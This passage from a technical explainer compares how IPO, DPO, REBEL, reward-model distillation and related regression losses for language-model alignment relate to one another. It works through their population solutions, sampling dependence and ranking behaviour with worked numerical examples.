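The proof needs independence so that the average of I for a fixed y is y's win rate against μ. If the opponent depended on y, the average would be a win rate against some other distribution. The proof also needs both responses to come from the same μ, because otherwise the two halves of the cross-term would involve win rates against different distributions. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, allow the two responses to have different sources when they describe preference data in general, but write the IPO loss only for pairs from one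 source.

The result can fail when the two responses in a pair come from different models. Suppose every pair contains one response from a model that always answers a and one from a model that answers b or c. People prefer a to either alternative 80% of the time, and always prefer b to c. Because b and c never appear in the same pair, the fitted policy raises or lowers their probabilities by the same factor, even though b has a higher win rate than c against any μ that includes both. Mixing models is harmless if each response is drawn independently from the same mixture, because the mixture is then μ. Pairing the best of several samples with the worst violates independence even if all the samples come from one model.

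Single labels can replace the preference probability in Proposition 3 because Ψ is the identity. A label is always 0 or 1, so for any Ψ the average of Ψ(I) is Ψ(0) + p(y ≻ y')(Ψ(1) − Ψ(0)), which is linear in the preference probability. Using single labels with any other bounded Ψ would therefore give IPO with a different τ, provided Ψ(1) is greater than Ψ(0). With the logit, the targets would be infinite.

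### Where the target 1/(2τ) comes from

The population loss has a target of 1/τ when y wins and 0 when it loses, while the IPO loss in common use has a target of 1/(2τ). The difference comes from the order of the responses. Each recorded comparison can enter the loss as (y_w, y_l) with I = 1 or as (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use both orders and average them, which also reduces the variance of the estimate. Writing h for h(y_w,y_l), and using the fact that swapping the responses only reverses its sign, we get

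½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, so dropping it leaves the loss (h − 1/(2τ))². Always listing the winner first while keeping the target 1/τ would be equivalent to running IPO with half the intended τ.

The constant 1/(2τ) is the target for one label, and the population solution can have a different margin. With two equally common responses, of which people prefer y 80% of the time, the expected loss is

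0.8(h − 1/(2τ))² + 0.2(h + 1/(2τ))²,

where h is now h(y,y'). The minimum is at h = 0.3/τ. The closed-form solution agrees, since y has a win rate of 65% against μ and y' has 35%. Disagreement among raters thus reduces the margin, much as it keeps DPO's margin finite.

Reaching the target doesn't guarantee that the model ranks the pair correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that the margin must be large enough to overcome the reference policy's bias. With τ = 0.1, a policy with zero loss still gives the rejected response a higher probability if the reference policy made it more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. Lowering τ to 0.01 would raise the target margin to 50 and overcome much larger biases, but would also weaken the KL penalty.

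### How the solution depends on the sampling distribution

IPO's population solution depends on μ because μ is the opponent in its objective. This is true even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose the rewards of a, b and c are 4, 3 and 0, and compare two datasets:

| Sampling distribution | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Change in the odds of a against b, IPO with τ = 0.1 | Same change, DPO with β = 1 |
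|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a, 5% b, 90% c | 94.5% | 89.6% | × 1.6 | × 2.7 |
| 5% a, 90% b, 5% c | 73.2% | 51.1% | × 9.1 | × 2.7 |

Both a and b beat c nearly every time, so their win rates are close when most opponents are c. The gap between their win rates is much larger when most opponents are b. DPO recovers the reward gap of 1 from either dataset, so its solution doesn't change.

DPO has this invariance only when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Suppose DPO gave the same solution for every μ with full support. We could choose a μ that puts almost all its weight on two responses, so the solution would have to match people's preference between them. Repeating this for every pair would show that one set of rewards explains all the preferences, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

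Sampling can also affect how fast DPO converges, even when it doesn't affect the solution. Shi, Zhou and Du show in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that, with exact gradients, DPO converges linearly under uniform sampling and quadratically under an online sampler they propose.

What μ represents determines whether IPO's dependence on it is a defect. If μ is a product's current model, the win rate against it measures improvement over that model. If μ is whatever mixture of models supplied a public dataset, there is little reason to care about beating it. Calandriello and colleagues mention this as a motive for methods that let the opponent change during training and look for a Nash equilibrium, which is less specific to the original data.

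### Does IPO rank the best response first?

IPO can fail to favour a Condorcet winner, which is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. The higher a response's average win rate against μ, the more IPO raises its probability relative to π_ref. A response that wins every comparison narrowly can therefore rank below one that wins a single comparison by a large margin. If π_ref is uniform, the final probabilities follow the same ranking.

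Suppose people prefer *a* to *b* and *a* to *c* 55% of the time each, and prefer *b* to *c* 95% of the time. Under uniform sampling, the win rates of *a*, *b* and *c* are 53%, 63% and 33%. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, IPO's optimal policy assigns 71% probability to *b* and only 26% to *a*, the Condorcet winner.

No fixed sampling distribution with full support rules this out for all possible preferences. Let a beat both b and c with probability 1/2 + ε. Then

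p(b≻μ) − p(a≻μ) = μ(c)(p(b ≻ c) − 1/2) − ε.

For any μ, b ranks first if ε is small enough and b beats c often enough. The ranking also depends on how common weak responses are in the data. With the preferences above, b ranks first if c makes up more than a ninth of the samples, and a ranks first if it makes up less.

Conversely, for any set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, some μ puts that winner first. If almost all samples from μ are the winner, its win rate is about 50% and every other response's is lower. But choosing such a μ requires knowing the winner before collecting the data, and it ensures only that the top response is right. Sometimes no μ gives the full order, even when preferences contain no cycles. In the next table, each entry is the probability that the row's response beats the column's. The order is a, b, c, d, and each response beats every later one.

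| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| b | 40% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| c | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| d | 40% | 30% | 40% | 50% |

Response a does 10 points better than b against a and b, and 10 points worse against c and d. IPO therefore ranks a above b only if a and b make up more than half of the samples. By the same reasoning, it ranks c above d only if c and d make up more than half, so it can't rank both a above b and c above d.

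IPO preserves the order under **strong transitivity**, which requires that if y beats y', then y does at least as well as y' against every opponent. Averaging over opponents can't reverse this advantage, so y has the higher win rate against any μ with full support. Bradley-Terry preferences are strongly transitive, so when that model holds, the choice of μ affects the size of IPO's margins but not their sign.

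DPO's rankings have the same weakness, even though its loss is so different. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a 2024 proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that Bradley-Terry rewards, fitted to arbitrary preferences, rank responses by their Borda count. In voting theory, this measures a candidate's average support against the others. The proof extends to any μ with full support when the pairs are independent draws from it. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss to zero gives, for each y,

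p(y≻μ) = E[σ(r(y) − r(y'))], with y' drawn from μ.

The right side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate receives a higher reward. The population solutions of DPO and IPO on such data therefore rank the responses identically and differ only in how far apart they place them. In the Condorcet example, DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference also favours b, choosing it 52% of the time, compared with 34% for a.

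This seems to conflict with an experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who tested both methods on four responses with partly cyclic preferences. They report that, at τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO favoured the first, which beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference. But if all pairs are equally common, the fourth response's win rate is 69% and the first's is 50%, so the fourth should rank first under both methods. DPO's population solution would choose it more than 99.9% of the time. Even the logit ΨPO objective gives the fourth response a higher score than the first, 0.82 against 0.60. The reported disagreement must therefore come from uneven or limited sampling of the pairs, or from incomplete optimisation.

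## Are REBEL and reward-model distillation the same regression?

REBEL's first round and reward-model distillation have the same loss formula if both start from π_ref and use the same pairs and rewards, and if η = 1/β. After that round, REBEL makes the fitted policy its new reference and samples again, while distillation stops. This regression has the same population solution as RLHF with those rewards, whether or not they reflect what people prefer.

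### Deriving both losses

At the start of a REBEL round, the model is at π_t. Gao and colleagues look for the policy that maximises expected reward minus 1/η times its KL divergence from π_t. This is the usual KL-regularised objective with π_t as the reference and β = 1/η, so the earlier closed form applies. The best next policy, π_next, satisfies

r(y) = (1/η) log(π_next(y)/π_t(y)) + (1/η) log Z

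for every response y. A network can't usually satisfy all these equations at once, so Gao and colleagues turn them into a regression. They replace π_next with a trainable policy π and penalise the squared difference between the two sides. Subtracting the equation for a second response, y', removes the partition function, as before, and leaves the loss

L_REBEL(π) = E[(h(y,y')/η − [r(y) − r(y')])²],

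where h measures movement away from π_t.

Fisch and colleagues start from DPO's implicit reward and fit its differences to differences in the scores of a separate reward model, the teacher. This gives

L_distill(π) = E[(βh(y,y') − [r(y) − r(y')])²],

where h measures movement away from π_ref.

In REBEL's first round, π_t is the initial policy. If that policy is π_ref and η = 1/β, the two losses are equal on every pair. For example, with β = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1.2, both have a target margin of 2.4. Their gradients are also equal, so the same optimiser on the same batches would produce the same model.

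Some later work uses the name REBEL for this fixed-reference form. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that REBEL's first round already fits the best policy relative to π_ref, and treats REBEL as a fixed-reference method. The "REBEL" in its comparisons therefore uses Fisch and colleagues' loss.

### What the shared formula leaves open

The formula doesn't specify where the responses come from. REBEL needs at least one newly sampled response in each pair, while distillation can use any collection of pairs. Fisch and colleagues reuse the pairs they trained the teacher on. IPO needs both responses to come independently from the same distribution, because its labels give the right target only on average. Reward regression has no such requirement, since the difference in rewards is the right target for each pair. Mixing sources therefore doesn't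 change the population solution, provided the pairs cover the responses.

After the first round, REBEL's loss no longer contains π_ref, so the two regressions use different reference policies. Gao and colleagues show that when REBEL solves each round's regression exactly, each round is a step of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method.

REBEL needs its reward function throughout training to score each round's new responses, whereas distillation can use stored scores. REBEL's reward function can be a learned model or an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary.

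### Value-based calibration

Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at a similar loss in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*. They object that DPO and related methods use only the order of the responses. If three responses score 5, 1.1 and 1, the last two are nearly equal, but an order-based loss still separates them as though the gap mattered. They trace this to how DPO removes the partition function Z. DPO substitutes the policy for the reward, so the reward's value disappears too. Subtracting the reward equations for two responses removes Z but keeps the difference in their rewards as a target.

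Their method, value-based calibration, minimises

(γh(y,y') − [r(y) − r(y')]/s(x))²,

where γ is a constant and s(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards among the sampled responses to the prompt. The target margin is therefore the reward gap divided by γs(x), as in distillation with a separate KL coefficient, β = γs(x), for each prompt. Take γ = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1. The target margin is 4 on a prompt where s is 0.5, but only 1 where s is 2. Distillation with β = 0.5 would have a target of 2 on both prompts. The population solutions agree only if the rewards have the same spread on every prompt.

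Dividing by s(x) stops prompts with widely spread scores from dominating training. It also enlarges small differences on prompts where all the responses are about equally good, and those differences may be mostly noise in the reward model.

Mao and colleagues sample several responses per prompt from the supervised fine-tuned model, form all the pairs and combine the squared errors so that the worst-fitting pairs get the most weight. An unrestricted policy can fit every pair exactly, so this weighting doesn't change the population solution, but it can change the result for a real network.

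### Why the minimiser is the best policy for the reward

Fisch and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects the regression to RLHF. In the notation used here, it says:

*Suppose π_ref gives every response a positive probability, every pair of responses has a positive probability of appearing in the training data, and each response has one fixed, finite reward. Then, for any β > 0, a policy that minimises the distillation loss over all possible policies also maximises expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref).*

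To prove this, let π_opt be the best policy for r. Its margins satisfy βh(y,y') = r(y) − r(y') for every pair, so its loss is zero. Zero is the lowest possible loss, so any other minimiser π also has zero loss. Since every pair has positive probability, π must fit every pair exactly, so it has the same margins as π_opt. The difference log π(y) − log π_opt(y) is then the same for all responses, which makes π a constant multiple of π_opt. Both policies sum to one over the responses, so the constant is 1 and the policies are identical.

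The proof works with less coverage than the theorem assumes. If every pair contained the same stored response y_0, and every other response was sometimes paired with it, zero loss would still determine every margin. As with DPO, the pairs only need to link all the responses, directly or indirectly.

Nor do the rewards have to be deterministic. If scores are noisy but average r(y) for each response, whatever its partner, the expected squared error on a pair is

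(βh(y,y') − [r(y) − r(y')])² + the variance of the noise.

The loss can no longer reach zero, but the same policy minimises it.

The unrestricted policy class is essential, however, because even exact rewards can't correct for a policy class that doesn't match them. In Gopalan and colleagues' three-response example, with β = 2, DPO and distillation of the exact rewards both make the best response less likely if nearly all the pairs compare the middle response with the worst. With all three pairs equally common, distillation sets the policy's one parameter, θ, to −0.25, while RLHF sets it to −0.33.

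Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, explains why RLHF and regression can produce different policies. RLHF minimises KL(π ‖ π_opt), an average over the policy's own responses, while regression minimises squared log-ratio errors over the sampled responses. Both objectives are zero at π_opt, but if the network can't represent π_opt, different policies can minimise them.

### How a teacher's errors reach the policy

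Theorem 1 doesn't involve human preferences, so it needs no Bradley-Terry assumption. The rewards could come from software tests, numerical ratings or a formula. For the same reason, the theorem guarantees only that the policy is the best one for the rewards in the loss.

Distillation can still depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption if the teacher was trained on comparisons. Suppose the teacher is r_fit, the reward that exactly minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data. With full coverage, distillation then gives the same policy that DPO and RLHF would give from that data. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences with uneven counts, this policy would favour a, although people's preferences don't support any ranking.

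To follow an error into the policy, write the teacher's score as r(y) + e(y), where r is the true reward and e is the error. The distilled policy is

π_distilled(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp([r(y) + e(y)]/β) ∝ π_opt(y) exp(e(y)/β).

An error e(y) that is the same for every response y to a prompt has no effect. Otherwise, the odds of y over y' are wrong by a factor of exp([e(y) − e(y')]/β). With β = 0.1, overrating one response by 0.3 relative to another makes its odds about 20 times too high.

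Large errors on rare responses can do the most damage. Suppose ordinary responses to a prompt have a true reward of 0, and a defective response has a true reward of −1 and a reference probability of 0.1%. The teacher scores the ordinary responses correctly but gives the defective one +1. Its mean squared error on responses from π_ref is only 0.004. The distilled policy produces the defective response 0.3% of the time with β = 1, 13% with β = 0.2, and 96% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, the policy's average true reward is −0.96, compared with −0.001 for the reference policy.

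RLHF with the same teacher has the same population solution, so distillation isn't the source of this failure. A separate teacher helps because developers have more ways to improve it. Fisch and colleagues point out that it can be larger than the policy, since nobody needs to run it after training, and that developers can regularise it separately. DPO's implicit reward model is the policy itself, so the two are the same size. Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version of distillation that trains against a set of plausible teachers, in case any one is wrong.

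### Estimating the prompt term instead

Subtraction requires two responses to each prompt, and REBEL processes both in the same update. In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that REBEL ran out of memory with a context limit of 16,384 tokens. Their method, A*-PO, avoids the second response by estimating the term that subtraction removes.

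That term is β log Z(x), which they call the optimal value. It is an average over responses from the reference policy:

V(x) = β log E[exp(r(x,y)/β)], with y drawn from π_ref.

If V is known, one response is enough for a regression:

(β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − [r(x,y) − V(x)])².

This loss is zero at π_opt for every response. In the earlier two-response example, where a has reward 0 and b has reward 1, V is 0.63, so the targets are −0.63 for a and 0.37 for b.

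A*-PO has two stages. Brantley and colleagues first sample N responses to each prompt from π_ref, which they can do in advance, and estimate V by replacing the expectation with the sample average. They then train on one response per prompt from the current policy, using the stored estimate.

V is harder to estimate for some reward distributions than for others. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate of Z takes about 10⁴⁰ samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1. This is because the average of exp(10r) depends mostly on responses whose rewards are about ten standard deviations above the mean, and these practically never appear in a sample.

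Rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise are much easier. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability p, then

V = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)),

so only p is unknown. Brantley and colleagues mainly study this case, and prove that the bias of their estimate shrinks quickly with N if p isn't too close to zero. In their experiments N is 8. On a problem that the reference policy solves 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight answers are wrong. The estimate is then 0, whereas with β = 0.5 the true value is 0.14. Brantley and colleagues give the option of dropping prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong.

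Zhang shows that this kind of estimate is never too high on average, because the logarithm of a sample average tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. In the extreme case, a single response is used both to estimate V and to train the policy. The estimate then equals that response's reward, so the target is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

### What a wrong estimate does to the policy

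A constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, but an error in V shifts the target of every response. No policy can then meet all the targets, because its probabilities must sum to one. The next table shows the resulting compromise in the two-response example, when the responses come from π_ref and V stays fixed during training.

| Value subtracted from the rewards | Resulting probability of b |
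|---|---|
| 0.40, the average reward | 76% |
| 0.63, the exact value | 83% |
| 0.90, an overestimate | 90% |

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the general solution. If ρ(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) and V_est is the value used, then

log ρ(y) + cρ(y) = [r(y) − V_est]/β,

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. If V_est is exact, c is zero and the solution is π_opt. An underestimate makes c positive, which restrains the responses whose probabilities would rise most. An overestimate makes c negative and exaggerates those increases.

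This bias disappears when the current policy generates the responses, though an error in V still adds noise to training. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that a term depending only on the prompt then averages out of the gradient. Its contribution is proportional to the average of ∇log π(y) over responses from π, which is zero.

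In one of A*-PO's departures from the theory, Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 to estimate V but β = 0.001 in the regression. For a problem with p = 5%, V is 0.14 at the larger β and 0.997 at the smaller one. The larger β gives a steadier estimate, because at β = 0.001 the estimate jumps from 0 to nearly 1 as soon as one sampled answer is correct. But with two different values of β, π_opt no longer minimises the regression loss on arbitrary data. This is less worrying because A*-PO's responses are nearly fresh.

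The same choice matters more in OAPL, a later method that Ritter, Oertell and colleagues introduced in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026). They generate responses with an older copy of the policy, up to 400 gradient steps behind, use that copy as the reference too, and estimate V from each prompt's group of responses. Sakhi and colleagues argue that OAPL also works better with a larger β for V because this lowers the estimate and makes the target policy more cautious. They propose replacing V with the group's average reward minus β, which keeps the target cautious without a second coefficient. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with OAPL's loss was stable for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token.

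### Fitting the prompt term, or changing the reward

Subtraction and estimation are closer than they look. Richemond and colleagues train a second network to predict V while they train the policy. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), needs only one rated response per prompt, such as an answer that a user marked with a thumbs up or down. Let u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For any fixed policy, the best prediction of V is the average of r(y) − βu(y) over responses from μ. Substituting it into the squared loss leaves a variance, and a variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws:

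Var(r(y) − βu(y)) = ½ E[(βh(y,y') − [r(y) − r(y')])²], with y and y' drawn independently from μ.

The right side is half the distillation loss, so if DRO's second network could fit V perfectly at every step, DRO and distillation on independent pairs would be the same optimisation problem. In practice, DRO uses that network's prediction in place of the second response. The network can share information between prompts, but its errors bias the policy, as in the table above.

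Zhang shows that, for a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracting the group's average r − βu from each response's r − βu gives the same loss as averaging over all pairs, up to a constant factor. REBEL is the case with two responses. The average has to include the log-ratio term, so it changes as the policy changes. Subtracting only the average reward would give the first row of the table. Ritter and colleagues list several later regression methods that use group baselines instead of estimating V, including REFUEL, AGRO and the method behind Kimi K2, a large open-weight model.

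*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) proposes removing DRO's second network and estimating Z from the dataset's responses to each prompt. A plain average over those responses estimates Z correctly only if they came from π_ref, and in public datasets they often didn't.

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by changing the reward. Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of responses from π_ref are evenly spread between 0 and 1, whatever the original scores looked like. The partition function is then exactly

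Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. A response better than all the reference policy's responses becomes about 10 times as likely, and a median response becomes about one-fifteenth as likely. We still have to estimate the quantiles from sampled responses, but this is far easier than estimating Z, because rare high scores no longer dominate the average.

QRPO's population solution is the best policy for the quantiles rather than for the original scores. If a judge always picks the response with the higher score, a response's quantile is also its win rate against π_ref. QRPO therefore has the same population solution as IPO with μ = π_ref, τ = β and labels from that judge, although QRPO doesn't need pairs.

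Matrenok and colleagues prefer single-response targets partly because training on pairs can let both responses' probabilities fall. In the earlier example where both responses became less likely, the pairwise loss is essentially zero if β = 1 and the reward gap is 1.6. A single-response loss would compare each log-ratio, −0.7 and −2.3, with its own target, and would penalise the drop if either response should have become more likely.

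## In what sense is IPO a special case of reward regression?

IPO has the same population solution as reward regression in which each response's reward is its win rate against μ, provided both responses in every pair are drawn independently from μ. Papers that call IPO a special case usually do so for a simpler reason, which is that its loss on a single labelled pair is the regression loss with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. That identity is correct, but it isn't enough to determine which policy IPO produces, because the same response can win one comparison and lose the next.

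### The loss on one labelled pair

Fisch and colleagues make the claim directly after Theorem 1, their proof that distillation finds the best policy for its rewards. They call the theorem a strict generalisation of IPO, which they say is the case where the pairs carry labels and the reward is 1 for y_w and 0 for y_l. Substituting these rewards into the distillation loss gives

(βh(y_w,y_l) − 1)² = β²(h(y_w,y_l) − 1/β)².

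IPO's loss is (h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2τ))², so the targets agree when β = 2τ. The two losses then differ only by a factor of 4τ², which doesn't change where the minimum is. With τ = 0.1 the factor is 0.04, so plain gradient descent would need a learning rate 25 times as high in the distillation form to take the same steps. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients, so it would produce almost the same model with either loss.

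Other papers state the identity with different constants. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a family of losses that fit the implicit reward gap to a target gap under some measure of distance. Distillation and IPO both use squared distance, but distillation's target is a reward model's score difference, while IPO's is fixed at 1/2. Setting βh = 1/2 gives h = 1/(2β), so β here equals τ, not 2τ. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) and *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) both write IPO's loss as a squared distance from 1, which requires β = 2τ if the margin is scaled by β. Later in their paper, Fisch and colleagues give IPO's target as 1/τ, twice the published value.

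These differences are harmless in theory but easy to get wrong in code. Suppose a developer uses a distillation program to run IPO, with rewards of 1 and 0, and copies τ = 0.1 into β. The target margin is then 10 instead of 5, so the program trains the model to raise the odds of the winner against the loser by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 148.

Objectives with the same formula can also differ in where their pairs come from. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* reduces each objective to a canonical form and groups those whose forms match. It separates IPO from DPO but groups IPO with IPO-MD, an online variant that samples its pairs from a mixture of the current policy and the reference. Since IPO's population solution depends on μ, two methods in the same group can still have different solutions.

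### Why Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly

Theorem 1 requires each response to have one fixed reward, but the 1 or 0 in the identity depends on the comparison. If a dataset records that A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, then B has a reward of 0 in its pair with A and 1 in its pair with C.

The proof of Theorem 1 starts from a policy with zero loss, but no such policy exists here. Zero loss would require all three margins to equal 1/β. Margins add, so if h(A,B) and h(B,C) both equal 1/β, then h(A,C) = h(A,B) + h(B,C) = 2/β. For the same reason, no reward function can have the same nonzero gap between winner and loser in all three pairs.

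Treating the 1 or 0 as a noisy reward doesn't help either. Regression works with noisy rewards if a response's average score doesn't depend on which response it is compared with. But B's average score is p(B ≻ A) when B is compared with A and p(B ≻ C) when B is compared with C, and these usually differ.

Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, also present IPO as a special case of a method that takes numerical rewards. They arrive from reinforcement learning, and for each pair they maximise

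[r(y) − r(y') − (β/2)h(y,y')] h(y,y').

Completing the square turns this into

([r(y) − r(y')]² − (βh(y,y') − [r(y) − r(y')])²) / (2β).

The first squared term doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising the expression is equivalent to reward regression. With rewards of 1 and 0, the maximum is at h = 1/β, as before. Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that their objective has the right solution even when the two responses come from different distributions, as long as the draws are independent and both distributions have the same support as π_ref. IPO, by contrast, needs both responses to come from the same μ.

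### Averaging the labels

The link can be repaired by working out what IPO's labels average to, and which rewards come closest to that average. Let z be +1 if y beats y' and −1 if it loses. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of both h and z, so whichever response we list first, IPO's loss is

(2τh(y,y') − z)²,

apart from the factor of 4τ².

If many raters judge the same pair, the mean label is m(y,y') = 2p(y ≻ y') − 1, which runs from −1 to +1. Averaging the loss over raters gives

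(2τh(y,y') − m(y,y'))² + 1 − m(y,y')².

The last two terms are the variance of the label and don't depend on the policy. So IPO fits its margins to the mean labels by squared error.

Let f(y) = 2τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that 2τh(y,y') = f(y) − f(y'). An unrestricted policy can give the scores f any values up to an additive constant, which cancels in the differences. Minimising the loss is therefore a least-squares projection of the mean labels m onto the set of score differences.

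At the minimum, the errors for each response must average to zero over its opponents:

E[m(y,y') − f(y) + f(y')] = 0.

If the draws are independent, the opponents of every response y have the same distribution, μ. The average of m(y,y') is then 2p(y≻μ) − 1, and the average of f(y') is the same number for every y. Choosing the free constant so that this number is zero leaves

f(y) = 2p(y≻μ) − 1.

Taking the difference between two responses and halving both sides gives τh(y,y') = p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ). This is reward regression with the win rate as the reward and a KL coefficient of τ, which agrees with Proposition 3 of the IPO paper.

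The win rate is a fixed number between 0 and 1 for each response, so Theorem 1 applies to it. IPO is therefore an instance of the theorem, but with a different reward from the one Fisch and colleagues name.

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, also describe IPO as RLHF with the win rate as its reward. They point out that the step from rewards to labels relies on this reward and won't generally work for others. A developer who wants the policy to maximise, say, the share of software tests passed can't achieve this by training with IPO on ordinary preference labels.

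### The match also holds for restricted policies

With independent draws, IPO and win-rate regression share more than a population solution. Let g(y) be 2τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for any policy, good or bad, and keep f for the best scores. Then

E[(g(y) − g(y') − z)²] = E[(g(y) − g(y') − [f(y) − f(y')])²] + a constant.

The cross-term is zero because f's errors average to zero for each response, so they are uncorrelated with any difference of scores. The two population losses therefore differ by the same amount at every policy, and the same policy minimises both, even if the network can represent only some policies.

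RLHF on the win rate shares a solution with IPO only when the policy is unrestricted, as with the other regressions. Hu and colleagues note that early stopping and weight decay also restrict the policy. They tested this for DPO on a problem with three responses, adding the same penalty on the size of the policy to both DPO and RLHF with the exact reward. Without the penalty, the two policies were practically identical, and the distance between them grew considerably as the penalty increased.

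### An older ranking problem

Statisticians had already studied this projection as a way to rank items from pairwise comparisons. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) treat comparisons as flows along the edges of a graph whose nodes are the items. They split each flow into differences between the items' scores and a cyclic part that no scores can produce. They find the scores by solving the same least-squares problem, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs.

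If every pair is compared equally often, the scores are the Borda count, which here is the win rate under a uniform μ. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) stresses that the Borda count requires complete and balanced data, and that least squares extends it to incomplete and unbalanced data. Least squares still gives scores on such data, but they are no longer win rates. The same is true of IPO's scores when its pairs aren't independent draws.

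Jiang and colleagues also use the size of the cyclic part to check the ranking. They argue that if the cyclic part is large, the data don't support any reasonable overall order. IPO's final loss can't be used for this check when each pair has a single label, because it also includes the variance of the labels. The next example shows how much larger that variance can be than the cyclic part.

### A worked example with three responses

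Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 3, 1 and 0, preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reference policy is uniform. The table shows the projection when μ is also uniform.

| Comparison | Reward gap | Preference probability | Mean label | Difference in fitted scores | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88.1% | 0.762 | 0.655 | 0.106 |
| B over C | 1 | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.356 | 0.106 |
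| A over C | 3 | 95.3% | 0.905 | 1.011 | −0.106 |

The mean labels can't all be score differences, because 0.762 and 0.462 add up to 1.224, not 0.905. Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 0.319 equally over the three comparisons. The fitted difference between A and C exceeds 1, which is impossible for a mean label.

These preferences contain no cycle in the usual sense, and a reward function explains them perfectly. The misfit arises because preference probabilities level off as reward gaps grow, while score differences must remain additive. The misfit adds only about 0.01 to the average squared error on a pair, compared with 0.46 from the variance of single labels.

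To find the policies, we divide each response's reward by the KL coefficient, take exponentials and normalise:

- **DPO or regression on the true rewards, with β = 1.** The exponentials of 3, 1 and 0 are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8. The policy chooses A 84% of the time, B 11% and C 4%.
- **IPO with τ = 1/4 and uniform μ.** A's win rate is the average of 50% against itself, 88.1% against B and 95.3% against C, or 77.8%. B's is 45.0% and C's is 27.2%. Dividing by τ gives 3.11, 1.80 and 1.09, with exponentials of 22.4, 6.1 and 3.0.
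- **IPO with τ = 1/4 and μ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).** Most opponents are now A, so the win rates fall to 58.3%, 21.8% and 11.5%. Dividing by τ gives 2.33, 0.87 and 0.46, with exponentials of 10.3, 2.4 and 1.6.

| Objective | Reward for A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO or regression on true rewards, β = 1, either μ | 3, 1, 0 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| IPO, τ = 1/4, uniform μ | 0.778, 0.450, 0.272 | 71% | 19% | 9% |
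| IPO, τ = 1/4, μ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.583, 0.218, 0.115 | 72% | 17% | 11% |

Setting τ = β/4 makes IPO and DPO agree when reward gaps are small. The gaps here are not small, so IPO's policy stays closer to the reference policy than DPO's does.

No other value of τ makes IPO match DPO exactly under uniform μ, because changing τ multiplies all of IPO's margins by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. IPO's margin of A over B is (0.778 − 0.450)/τ and its margin of B over C is (0.450 − 0.272)/τ, a ratio of 1.84, while the ratio for DPO is 2.

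Tuning τ leaves only a small mismatch, though. With τ = 0.164, IPO gives the correct margin of 2 between A and B, and a margin of 1.09 instead of 1 between B and C. All three probabilities are within half a percentage point of DPO's. Most of the difference between the first two rows of the table therefore comes from the value of τ.

The skewed distribution gives a ratio of 3.52, which is further from 2, because B and C have similar win rates when most opponents are A. The ratio varies continuously with μ and equals 2 when μ is about (0.404, 0.298, 0.298). With that μ and τ = 1/6, IPO reproduces DPO's policy. But a developer would already need to know the rewards to choose such a μ.

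### Labels that make the two regressions identical

IPO fails to recover the true rewards in this example because of the way raters turn rewards into preferences. The squared loss isn't to blame. Suppose the raters followed a straight line instead of the logistic curve:

p(y ≻ y') = 1/2 + (r(y) − r(y'))/6.

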